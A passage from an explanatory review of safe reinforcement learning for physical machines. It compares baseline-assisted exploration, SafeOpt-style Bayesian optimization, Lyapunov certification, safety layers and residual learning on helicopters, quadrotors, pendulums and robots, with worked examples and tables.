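Like PI-SRL, PR-SRL learned a near-optimal policy from the poor baseline but not from the very poor one. It crashed in both cases, mostly early in learning, but far less often than PI-SRL and less often than the baselines themselves. Even a policy that crashes on most flights may choose reasonable actions on most steps, which could explain why using the baseline more often helped. Having fewer crashes would help little with a real helicopter, since the baseline flies the first episode alone and the very poor one would probably crash it.

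More recent work on robots learning to walk also suggests that a flawed helper can be useful. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a separate recovery policy takes over whenever a simulated robot leaves a region the designer has marked as safe. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, hosts a summary of an earlier version, which was tested on three simulated robots. The recovery policy was unreliable on one of them, a four-legged robot called Ant, but the method still had 48 times fewer falls during training than PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a recovery policy.

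### When a rescue takes several steps

PR-SRL makes a new random choice at every step, so the baseline may lose control in the middle of a rescue. At the edge of the known region, the learner acts on about one step in four. Suppose a recovery takes ten consecutive baseline actions, or one second of helicopter flight. If the distance stays at θ throughout, the chance of an uninterrupted second is

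$$0.73^{10}\approx 0.04.$$

At 1.5 θ with $k = 6$, the chance of asking the baseline for help rises to about 83 per cent, but the machine is already well outside the known states. With PI-SRL, the baseline takes over later but stays in control until the machine returns to a known state. With PR-SRL, the baseline helps earlier, but its help may be interrupted.

An interruption does little harm if the learner and the baseline would act in roughly the same way. The learner adds a small amount of noise to a stored action, and many stored actions come from the baseline. A hovering helicopter also has only one target, so both policies push it in broadly the same direction. This may be why random handover worked so well in that task.

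García and Fernández did not include the parking task in 2019, though it would be a harder test. In that task, the baseline and the learner end up passing the obstacle on opposite sides. If control alternated at random between them in front of the obstacle, the car could drive straight into it, even though either policy alone would have avoided it.

A legged robot faces a similar problem when it stumbles, because it has to move a foot, put it down and shift its weight in the right order. Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) describes a system for four-legged robots with a deterministic handover. A recovery policy takes over when the robot enters a set of states that are close to unsafe but still recoverable. The goal was for the robot never to fall, whatever the learner did. In tests on a real robot, it fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes, which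 is short of the goal but a good record for learning on hardware.

PR-SRL could use part of this approach and still ask for help early. Once the program has called the baseline, it could leave the baseline in control for a fixed number of steps, or until the distance has fallen well below θ. The owner would have to know roughly how long a recovery takes, and the learner would have fewer steps to explore.

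### A humanoid robot learns to walk faster

In walking, as in parking but not in hovering, better performance can bring a machine closer to failure. A robot that takes longer or quicker steps covers more ground but has less time to correct a mistake. García and Shafie (2020) tested PR-SRL on this problem with a real NAO robot in *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The NAO is a humanoid up to 58 centimetres tall (Kara and Gökçen, *Review of studies on NAO robot*).

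The baseline was a preset walking configuration. Walking programs have many parameters, such as step size and speed. An engineer can fairly easily find a combination that works, but making the robot faster is hard because a bad combination can make it fall.

The robot learned to walk faster than it did with the preset configuration. García and Shafie also report that PR-SRL learned drastically faster than state-of-the-art algorithms and caused fewer falls during learning. Their abstract gives these results only as comparisons, without the number of falls or the walking speed, so an owner can't judge from it how much damage to expect or whether the extra speed is worth it. A reduction in falls is also a weaker result than the crash-free runs in simulation.

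The result still matters, because García and Fernández had left tests on real machines to future work. It shows that the method can improve a working controller despite the imperfect sensors and motors of a real robot. But a small robot that falls from 58 centimetres can survive mistakes that would end the experiment on an adult-sized humanoid.

*STRIDE* (2026) gives an idea of how many falls a baseline might prevent. Its method reduced the average number of falls from over 2,000 to 440 as simulated humanoids learned to walk from scratch, each with 83 minutes of experience. In the runs that succeeded, 99 per cent of the falls came before the robot could walk. A robot that can already walk can skip that phase, which is probably the largest reduction in falls a baseline can offer. But the simulated robots only had to reach a fixed speed of 0.5 metres per second, so these figures don't show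 how often a robot that already walks would fall while learning to go faster.

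## A quadrotor and a pendulum: changing only what a statistical model certifies as safe

In many working controllers, as in the NAO robot's walking program, an engineer has fixed the form and only some numbers can still change. PI-SRL and PR-SRL check safety only by measuring how far the machine is from states it has visited. With just a few numbers to adjust, a learner can instead predict how well each new setting will perform, estimate how wrong that prediction could be, and try only settings that should be safe even if the prediction is that far off.

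*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) did this on a real quadrotor by adapting SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues had published the same year. SafeOpt is a form of *Bayesian optimization*, a family of methods for problems where only a few experiments are practical. These methods fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment.

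### Predicting the performance of untested settings

The quadrotor was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and its task was to move one metre sideways and stop. The controller set the desired tilt $u$ from the position $x$ and the speed $\dot x$:

$$u=k_1(x-x_{\text{target}})+k_2\dot x.$$

The learner could change only the two *gains*, $k_1$ and $k_2$. Both started at −0.4, which kept the drone stable but made it respond poorly. Each experiment lasted five seconds. Its score was the negative of a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, so a higher score was better.

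A *Gaussian process* turns the scores so far into a prediction for every other pair of gains. For a setting $z$, it gives a predicted score $\mu(z)$ and a standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(z)$, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. The *kernel* is a formula for how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated, depending on the distance $d$ between them. Berkenkamp and colleagues used

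$$\text{correlation}=\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,d}{\ell}\Big)e^{-\sqrt3\,d/\ell},$$

with the *length-scale* $\ell$ set to 0.05. Two settings 0.05 apart then have a correlation of 0.48, and two settings 0.1 apart have a correlation of only 0.14. One flight therefore provides a good deal of information about settings very close by and almost none about distant ones. For those, the model falls back on a default prediction with a wide margin of error.

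### Choosing the next flight

The designer picks a minimum acceptable score, $J_{\min}$, and the *safe set* consists of all settings whose pessimistic prediction reaches it:

$$\mu(z)-\beta\,\mathrm{sd}(z)\ \ge\ J_{\min}.$$

The number $\beta$ determines how pessimistic the prediction is, and in the quadrotor experiment it was 2.

Suppose the minimum is 0.4. A candidate with a predicted score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a lower bound of 0.45, so the drone may fly it. A candidate with a higher predicted score of 0.7 but a standard deviation of 0.2 has a lower bound of 0.3, so the algorithm rejects it. If the model is right, the second candidate has a 6.7 per cent chance of scoring below the minimum, compared with 0.1 per cent for the first. If flights with nearby settings later reduced the second candidate's standard deviation to 0.15 and left its predicted score unchanged,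 its lower bound would reach 0.4 and the drone could fly it.

This check avoids one of PI-SRL's weaknesses. PI-SRL keeps exploring beside a wall as long as the state is familiar, but SafeOpt rejects a setting whose predicted score is too near the minimum, even if the setting is close to one it has tested.

The algorithm still has to decide which safe setting to try. It considers two groups:

- **Possible winners.** These are safe settings whose optimistic prediction, $\mu+\beta\,\mathrm{sd}$, is at least as high as the best pessimistic prediction for any setting.
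- **Possible expanders.** The algorithm imagines that a flight with the setting achieves its optimistic prediction. If that result would bring at least one new setting into the safe set, the setting is a possible expander.

The algorithm picks the setting from the two groups with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic predictions. In the example, suppose another safe setting has a pessimistic prediction of 0.69. The first candidate's optimistic prediction is only 0.65, so it can no longer be the best setting, and the drone would fly it only if the result could enlarge the safe set. When the experiments end, the algorithm recommends the setting with the highest pessimistic prediction.

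### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the range of both gains into a grid of 10,000 combinations and deliberately included positive gains that were certain to crash the drone. The drone made 30 flights. The algorithm first tried gains very close to the starting ones, then moved farther away to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising region. No flight scored below the minimum, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target.

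SafeOpt used 30 five-second flights, or two and a half minutes of flying, whereas PI-SRL used 5,000 ten-minute flights in the helicopter simulator. The comparison favours SafeOpt because it had only two numbers to tune, while PI-SRL had tens of thousands of stored actions. It still suggests that an owner whose controller has only a few adjustable numbers should start by tuning those. However, by the rule of three, 30 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

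Anyone repeating the experiment will have to correct the published definition of the minimum, which requires a cost no higher than 95 per cent of the starting controller's and so excludes the starting controller itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the minimum must be slightly below the starting performance, because otherwise the algorithm cannot certify any neighbouring settings. A limit of 105 per cent would fit that explanation. Even with that limit, the published noise and uncertainty values would require about 20 flights with the starting gains before the lower bound on their performance reached the minimum, so the program probably used other values.

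The experiment also used poor performance as a proxy for danger. This is reasonable for instability, since an unstable drone soon scores badly. But a controller with high gains can track its target accurately on average and still overshoot or demand more than the motors can deliver. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to handle several safety limits separate from performance. The quadrotor tries a setting only if it satisfies all of them with high probability.

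### The same kind of search without a safe set

Ordinary Bayesian optimization has no such restriction. It often tries the setting with the highest optimistic prediction, which at first tends to be the setting farthest from any data. On the quadrotor's grid, this would have been the corner where both gains are 0.1. With those gains, the controller is unstable and the drone tilts away from its target.

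In *Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Kernels for Robot Control*, Martinez-Cantin (2017) ran ordinary Bayesian optimization on the simulated competition helicopter. The policy had the same form as the organisers' weak baseline, with 12 adjustable weights. The search began with 40 policies spread evenly over the possible weights. Very few stayed in the air for more than a few control steps, and most received the worst possible score.

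Crashes like these are wasteful as well as destructive. *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* (Martinez-Cantin, 2016) gives the example of a walking robot. If every fall earns the same penalty, the score is almost flat except in a small region of successful policies, where small changes to the policy affect it strongly. An ordinary kernel assumes that the score varies equally fast everywhere, so it fits either the flat region or the successful one badly. Martinez-Cantin's method adds a second kernel for one local region and estimates that region's location from the data. On the helicopter, ordinary Bayesian optimization improved slowly, while this method made much better use of the few good policies and improved quickly, although it still had to go through crashes to find them.

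SafeOpt is meant to stay out of the flat region by starting from a setting that works. It would have had a different problem with this helicopter, because it checks settings on a grid. At the quadrotor's resolution of 100 values per parameter, two gains have 10,000 combinations and 12 weights have $10^{24}$.

### Certifying states instead of settings

SafeOpt scores complete experiments, so somebody must return the machine to its starting position after each one, and the result applies only to the task used in those experiments. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) removed both restrictions in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They used a Gaussian process to learn how the machine moves, and certified the states from which a policy can bring it back to its target.

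Their test case was a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. If $\psi$ is its angle from the vertical, its motion follows

$$ml^2\ddot\psi=gml\sin\psi-\lambda\dot\psi+u,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $l$ the length, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\lambda$ the friction and $u$ the motor's torque. The torque has a limit. Once a motionless pendulum leans so far that $gml\sin\psi$ exceeds the limit, no policy can stop it from falling.

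A *region of attraction* is a set of states from which a policy always returns to the target without leaving the set. Checking this directly would mean following the pendulum's motion forever from every starting state. With a *Lyapunov function*, it is enough to check a single step from each state. The function assigns each state $s$ a number $v(s)$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice of function.

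Suppose that one step under the policy always lowers $v$ from any state where $v$ is at most some level $c$. The machine then stays within this set of states, and because $v$ keeps falling, it eventually reaches the target. Similarly, a marble rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy until it rests at the bottom.

With a learned dynamics model, the next state is uncertain, so the check has to be pessimistic. Berkenkamp and colleagues also had to check a finite grid of states in place of the infinitely many real ones. The policy passes at a grid state $s$ if

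$$v(\hat s')+L_v\,\beta\,\mathrm{sd}\ <\ v(s)-L_\Delta\tau.$$

Here $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $\mathrm{sd}$ is the uncertainty of that prediction. The constant $L_v$ is the steepest slope of $v$, which converts uncertainty about the state into uncertainty about its value. On the right, $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and $L_\Delta$ limits how much the change in $v$ can differ between nearby states, so the last term accounts for states that lie between grid points.

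For instance, suppose the current value is 1.00 and the margin for the gaps is 0.02, so the state passes only if the upper bound on the next value is below 0.98. The predicted next value is 0.90. If the model's uncertainty adds 0.12, the upper bound is 1.02 and the state fails. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.05, the upper bound falls to 0.95 and the state passes.

### How the certified region grows

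Learning starts from a policy that needs to work only close to the target. This is a much weaker demand than García and Fernández's, whose baseline has to help in states it doesn't normally visit. In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues derived the initial policy from a deliberately wrong model of the pendulum, with too little mass and no friction. It pushed too weakly and could balance the pendulum only from a small range of states. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

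1. Adjust the policy, a small neural network, to lower its predicted long-term cost, with a penalty for failing the Lyapunov check.
2. Find the largest level $c$ for which every grid state with a value up to $c$ passes. These states are the new certified region.
3. Within that region, consider actions that keep the pendulum inside it even in the pessimistic case, and pick the state and action whose outcome is most uncertain.
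4. Use the current policy to drive the pendulum to that state, take the action, and add the result to the model's data.

The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more states pass and the region can grow. If a policy update shrinks the region, the algorithm can return to the previous policy and its certificate. The current policy also serves as the backup during exploration, taking over when the pendulum reaches the edge of the region.

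The pendulum never fell during the 50 measurements. By the end, the certified region had grown and lay entirely inside the true region of attraction, which Berkenkamp and colleagues could calculate because they knew the simulator's equations. The new policy also performed far better than the initial one.

An earlier pendulum study, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), shows why the data matter. It kept the policy fixed and estimated the policy's region of attraction in two ways. The estimate that relied only on a model with the wrong mass and friction included states from which the pendulum would fall. The estimate that also accounted for the model's errors, learned from data, stayed inside the true region.

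The 2017 method has two important limits. First, it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, which would not be true of a helicopter in gusty wind. Second, it checks states on a grid, and the number of states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. With 100 levels per variable, a pendulum's two variables make 10,000 states, while the hovering helicopter's 12 would again make $10^{24}$. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the check need not run in real time, since the machine can safely use its last certified policy while the computer works on the next. For larger machines, they suggest a grid that is fine only where it has to be.

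### The number that makes the bounds valid

Both methods rely on the true function staying within $\beta$ standard deviations of the prediction. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that users of SafeOpt rarely have a sound way to choose $\beta$. This problem affects all three experiments above that used $\beta=2$, on the quadrotor and both pendulums.

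Two standard deviations sounds cautious. If the model is right, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. But the edge is where an expanding search spends much of its time. Thirty independent flights with settings at the edge would have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe one. The bounds must also hold for every setting and every round at once, which takes a larger $\beta$. One valid choice is

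$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(I+K_t/\lambda)}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the bounds fail, $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and $K_t$ is the table of kernel values between the settings tested so far. A user can calculate or reasonably estimate all of these.

The difficulty is $B$, an upper limit on the complexity of the unknown function. Its technical name is the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm*. If the function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps centred at points $z_i$ with heights $\alpha_i$, then

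$$\text{norm}^2=\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(z_i,z_j),$$

where $k$ is the kernel. A single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and a hundred such bumps, far apart, have a norm of 10. A quadrotor's owner may know its weight and its motors' limits, but Fiedler and colleagues found no way to turn that kind of knowledge into a limit on this norm. Practitioners therefore replace the whole formula with a constant, usually 2 or 3, and lose the guarantee.

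To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times per function, with 20 tests in each run:

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test, all functions | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, limit too low (B = 2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
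| SafeOpt, correct limit (B = 10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, limit too high (B = 20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, their alternative | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With $\beta=2$, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe on the worst of the 100 functions, while the average across the functions was about one run in 25. An owner can't tell beforehand which kind of function a machine has, so the average isn't very reassuring. The table also shows the problem with choosing a very large limit. With $B$ at twice its true value, the search was safe mostly because it never started in two thirds of runs.

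A wrong length-scale can also lead to unsafe tests, even when $B$ is correct. When the length-scale was four times too long, the model wrongly treated distant settings as similar, and the search made unsafe tests. Fiedler and colleagues report such tests in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 9.43 per cent of runs on the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case. The problem also occurs outside synthetic functions. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 hardware studies, cites a 2019 application in which poorly chosen model settings led to safety violations.

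### A limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to base safety on two quantities that engineers can interpret. One is a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the most that the score can change per unit of change in the settings. The other is the largest possible measurement error, $E$. If a test at setting $z_0$ gives a score $y$, then every setting $z$ that satisfies

$$y-E-L\,d(z_0,z)\ge J_{\min}$$

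is certain to be safe, where $d$ is the distance between the settings. If the minimum is 0.4, the measured score 0.55, the largest error 0.02 and the steepest slope 2, all settings within $0.13/2=0.065$ of the tested one are safe.

The resulting algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but a bad model can now only lead to wasted experiments. The safety guarantee holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are correct, but LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best setting it can safely reach.

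LoSBO's good results in the table depended on a valid $L$, which Fiedler and colleagues obtained by measuring the slope of each test function and adding 10 per cent. The owner of a real machine can't do this. In a shorter paper for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Stenger and colleagues agree that a simulation could help but warn that finding $L$ is not trivial. The original SafeOpt also needed such a constant, which was left out of the quadrotor experiment because it was one more number to tune.

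A single slope limit can also be very restrictive near instability. Suppose a machine's error is multiplied by a factor $q$ at every step. Over 350 steps, the length of one quadrotor experiment, an error of 1 shrinks to almost nothing if $q=0.95$ and grows to about 26 million if $q=1.05$. An $L$ large enough to account for that difference would allow only tiny changes to the controller everywhere else. The designer can avoid this by capping the score of a failed run, although the score may still drop steeply to the cap.

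SafeOpt with $\beta=2$ can still be useful. Stenger and colleagues list successful applications to quadrotors, rotating drives and legged robots, and they describe the usual shortcut as cautious behaviour without a guarantee. If a machine can survive a few crashes, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a method that allows for crashes and learns from them. For a machine that can't survive a crash, a constant's success on other robots is weak evidence that it is safe to use.

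### Estimating the limit from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) keep the norm but estimate it during the search. After each experiment, their program generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements and calculates the norm of each. It discards the largest norms, slightly fewer than 80 of them, and uses the next largest as $B$. As an extra precaution, a neural network supplies a lower limit for the estimate. As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate becomes tighter. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for only two.

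With the settings they used, Tokmak and colleagues prove that one can be 99 per cent confident that the chance of a completely safe search is at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89 per cent. A risk of up to 11 per cent would be too much for an expensive machine, though a user could choose stricter settings and accept slower progress. The proof also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms, which they acknowledge is a form of prior knowledge. The user no longer has to guess a single number but still has to trust how the program generates its functions.

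They also made the search more local. A function may be steep near instability and gentle elsewhere, so a single limit on its steepness over the whole range is needlessly high in the gentle parts. Their program draws small cubes around each tested setting and estimates a separate limit in each. It also gives each cube its own grid, which can be much finer than one grid over the whole range.

Tokmak and colleagues mainly tested their method on six simulated machines. They trained a policy for each one, then changed the simulation, for example by adding wind, so that the policy was still safe but no longer optimal. The learner could add a constant correction to each action, so it had between one and eight numbers to tune, depending on the machine. It improved all six policies without an unsafe test. SafeOpt often violated the safety limits when given a low guess for the norm, and even crashed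 a simulated lunar lander, while with a high guess it mostly made little progress or stopped early. On a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm has to keep upright, the new method tuned two gains in 30 experiments, all safe.

Tuning eight numbers is progress for this family of methods. Fiedler and colleagues consider grid-based versions of SafeOpt impractical for more than about three, and according to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), these versions may fail to enlarge the safe set beyond ten. Fiedler and colleagues' version without a grid, LoS-GP-UCB, searches the safe region around each tested setting separately, and they tried it on artificial functions with up to ten inputs. The helicopter baseline has 12 weights. The neural networks usually used as policies have thousands, and Tokmak and colleagues kept the network weights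 fixed in their experiments while the learner adjusted the corrections.

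## Robots and simulated spacecraft: limiting the learner's actions

An engineer can check each action just before it reaches the motors, instead of certifying the controller's settings. The check then covers only the few numbers in the action, however many settings the controller has.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a check of this kind, the *safety layer*, in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. It replaces an action that would break a limit with the nearest action that should stay within the limits. They designed it for machines whose operators have plenty of logged data but cannot describe the rule behind the logged actions, because people or complicated software chose them.

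### The nearest action within the limit

The layer works with *safety signals*, measured quantities such as a temperature that must not rise above a limit. For a distance that must not become too small, the signal can be the distance with a minus sign. A model predicts the signal one step ahead:

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)\cdot a,$$

where $c(s)$ is the signal now, $s'$ is the next state and $a$ is the action. The *sensitivity* $g(s)$ has one number for each number in the action, and gives the change in the signal per unit of that number. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A small neural network calculates the sensitivity from the state, and Dalal and colleagues fit it to logged steps by least squares.

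Suppose the learner proposes the action $\mu$ and the limit is $C$. If $c+g\cdot\mu\le C$, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the layer needs the closest action that satisfies the limit. The actions that exactly meet the limit form a flat boundary (a line if the action has two numbers, a plane if it has three), and the shortest way to a flat boundary is at right angles to it. That direction is $g$, so the answer has the form $a=\mu-\lambda g$. Putting this into the limit gives

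$$c+g\cdot\mu-\lambda\,(g\cdot g)=C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{c+g\cdot\mu-C}{g\cdot g}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, no correction is necessary, so a single formula covers both cases:

$$a=\mu-\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c+g\cdot\mu-C}{g\cdot g}\Big)\,g.$$

For example, suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is (0.5, 0) and the proposed action is (1, 0). The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Since $g\cdot g=0.25$, $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the correction is 1.2 × (0.5, 0) = (0.6, 0). The machine takes the action (0.4, 0), which brings the predicted signal down to the limit of 1. If the proposal had been (1, 0.7), the layer would have changed it to (0.4, 0.7), because the second number doesn't affect this signal.

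When there are several signals, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. This gives the right answer as long as no more than one limit requires a correction at a time. The calculation takes three lines of code.

### Balls and spaceships

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the learner set the velocity of a ball, which had to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. The ball moved along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other, and the episode ended if it left that region. In the other two tasks, the learner fired a spaceship's engines to reach a target, either in a corridor or inside a diamond of four walls. The episode ended if the ship's bow touched a wall.

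The layer's limits were stricter than the real ones, to leave room for braking. The ball's region and the spaceship's corridor were each 1 unit wide, and the layer's limits lay 0.1 inside the region's edges and 0.05 inside the corridor's walls.

The learner started from a random policy, but with the safety layer it had no violations in any of ten runs on any of the four tasks. Dalal and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, a penalty for coming near the edge, with six different widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and no width was consistently best. The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, the learner succeeded only with the layer, because without it the ship kept hitting a wall and starting again before it found the target.

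The count of zero violations covers only test episodes, which alternated with the training episodes, although Dalal and colleagues state that the layer prevented violations throughout training. It also excludes the 1,000 episodes of purely random actions per task that supplied the model's data. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a limit. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues expect a conservative backup controller to take over at that point, so the operator would have to set the limit well short of damage.

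The baseline policy's own logs may be a poor substitute for data from random actions. If the controller always takes the same action in the same state, its logs don't show what a different action would have done there. A result from Dalal and colleagues suggests that this matters. When they collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the model's predictions became more accurate on similar data, but the safety layer worked less well.

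Other researchers have had mixed results with the method. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) found that in a cart-pole test the method broke limits less often than a penalty did and learned just as fast, but its safety margin needed careful tuning. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) trained the layer's model on a million random steps in a task where a robot pushes an object past obstacles. The layer did no better than the paper's own method on either reward or safety, and the paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning an accurate model. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig could not get the method to converge on a simulated drone.

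### Corners, momentum and dead ends

A robot in the corner of a room must respect two limits at once. Suppose two signals are both at 0.8, each with a limit of 1. One has sensitivity (0.5, 0) and the other (0, 0.5), and the learner proposes the action (1, 1), which would raise both signals to 1.3. The formula corrects only one of them, so the action becomes (0.4, 1) and the robot hits the second wall. The correct action is (0.4, 0.4), which brings both signals exactly to their limit.

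Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their own tasks, but they suggest either merging two walls into one signal, the distance to the nearer wall, or checking every combination of limits that could matter. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) took the second approach for a simulated quadrotor in *CALOS*. Their layer has five limits, four on tilt and one that requires a Lyapunov function to keep falling. The layer can adjust three torques, so at most three limits can determine the answer together. That leaves 26 combinations (no limits, five single limits, ten pairs and ten triples), few enough for a computer to check at every step.

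Delayed effects are a more serious problem. If the action is zero, the model always predicts that the signal will not change. This is correct for the ball, because the action sets its velocity, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting. Its engines change its speed first and its position only later, so the model underestimates the danger of speed.

A ship that can brake at 1 unit per second squared needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop from speed $v$, which is 0.125 units at a speed of 0.5. A margin of 0.05 is enough only at speeds up to about 0.32. The layer acts as an emergency brake, because thrust affects the position so little that the formula produces an enormous push away from the wall as soon as the ship enters the margin. But the engines can deliver only their maximum thrust. In the published tasks, the margin and the simulator's built-in friction were apparently enough for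 the speeds the ship reached.

If this ship is 0.1 units from a wall and moving towards it at a speed of 0.5, it will hit the wall whatever the engines do, because the mistake happened several steps earlier. A layer that corrects actions must also output an action when its limits contradict each other. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) lets the calculation exceed the limits at a penalty, so that it always returns an action. In that case, Cesareo and colleagues' layer would leave the learner's action uncorrected, limited only by the motors' physical range.

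They never needed this fallback, because their calculation found a solution at every step of every test. But the quadrotor broke its limits when it started far from its path, rolling up to 99.9 degrees against a limit of 60. It stayed within the roll limit when it started on the path used in training. A possible explanation is that the calculation doesn't limit the torques, so its solution may have required more torque than the motors could deliver.

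### A learned correction on top of the baseline

Dalal and colleagues' learner starts from nothing, and a baseline controller would serve only as an emergency backup. *Residual learning* keeps the baseline in use at every step. The machine's action is

$$a=\pi_{\text{baseline}}(s)+\pi_{\text{learned}}(s),$$

where the baseline never changes and the learner adjusts only the second term, the *residual*. If the residual is zero, the machine behaves exactly as before. PI-SRL's random noise around stored actions is also a small deviation from a known action, but a residual is a policy in its own right and can respond to things the baseline ignores.

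Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) introduced the method on a real robot arm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, at about the same time as Silver and colleagues developed it independently in simulation. The arm had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-designed controller succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were turned by up to 20 degrees. Contact and friction are hard to model, and the controller had no way to deal with blocks that were out of place.

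With a learned residual, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with turned blocks and still succeeded in all 20 with straight ones. It learned to nudge the standing blocks into position. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the robot. A learner without the baseline took longer, performed worse and moved the arm through a wider range of positions, which Johannink and colleagues describe as potentially dangerous. They also drove the arm with a compliant low-level controller, which gives way on contact, so a wrong correction was less likely to break anything.

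### A humanoid with two five-fingered hands

Many recent baselines are neural networks that imitate human demonstrations. Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) improved two of these on a wheeled humanoid robot in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*. The robot has 29 joints in its arms, hands and head. The baseline takes in camera images and outputs a sequence of actions. A learner that controlled the whole sequence would have to output 870 numbers at once. The residual changes only the next action, so it outputs 29.

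In the first task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. In the second, it had to pick up a soft package, pass it from the right hand to the left and put it in a box. The only reward was a 1 for success.

| | Demonstrations behind the baseline | Practice attempts | Robot time | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolly ball | about 1,000 (four objects) | 134 | about 15 minutes | 14% | 64% |
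| Package | about 900 | 343 | about 76 minutes | 23% | 64% |

Ankile and colleagues ran the old and new policies from the same starting arrangement to compare them fairly, and the evaluators did not know which policy was running. The improvement is large for so little practice, although the robot still failed more than a third of its attempts.

The robot had other protection besides the baseline. Sensors in its wrists enforced limits on force, and a program checked for collisions between the robot's parts. A person reset the scene after every attempt and judged whether it had succeeded. Ankile and colleagues report how often the robot succeeded but not how often the force limits or collision checks had to stop it, so their results don't show how safe the residual would be on its own.

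They do credit the baseline with making the robot gentler. Policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. But the baseline also keeps the learned policy close to its own way of doing the task, so the policy cannot discover a fundamentally different one. In the parking task, for example, a residual learner would probably have kept to the long route above the obstacle.

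### Small corrections, large errors

Engineers usually limit the size of the residual. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) reports that a low limit leaves the baseline's mistakes uncorrected, while a high one makes learning unstable. A limit of 0.3 worked on all three of its tasks. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) scales the residual down because learning usually collapsed when the residual took the robot too far from the situations in the demonstrations.

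These limits keep learning stable, but they don't say how far the machine can stray. That also depends on how strongly the baseline pulls it back. Suppose the baseline multiplies the machine's error by a factor $q$ at every step, and the residual adds a constant push $b$:

$$e_{t+1}=q\,e_t+b.$$

The error stops changing when $e=qe+b$, which gives $e=b/(1-q)$. With a push of 0.1 and a starting error of zero, the results are:

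| Factor q | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps | Error settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1 |
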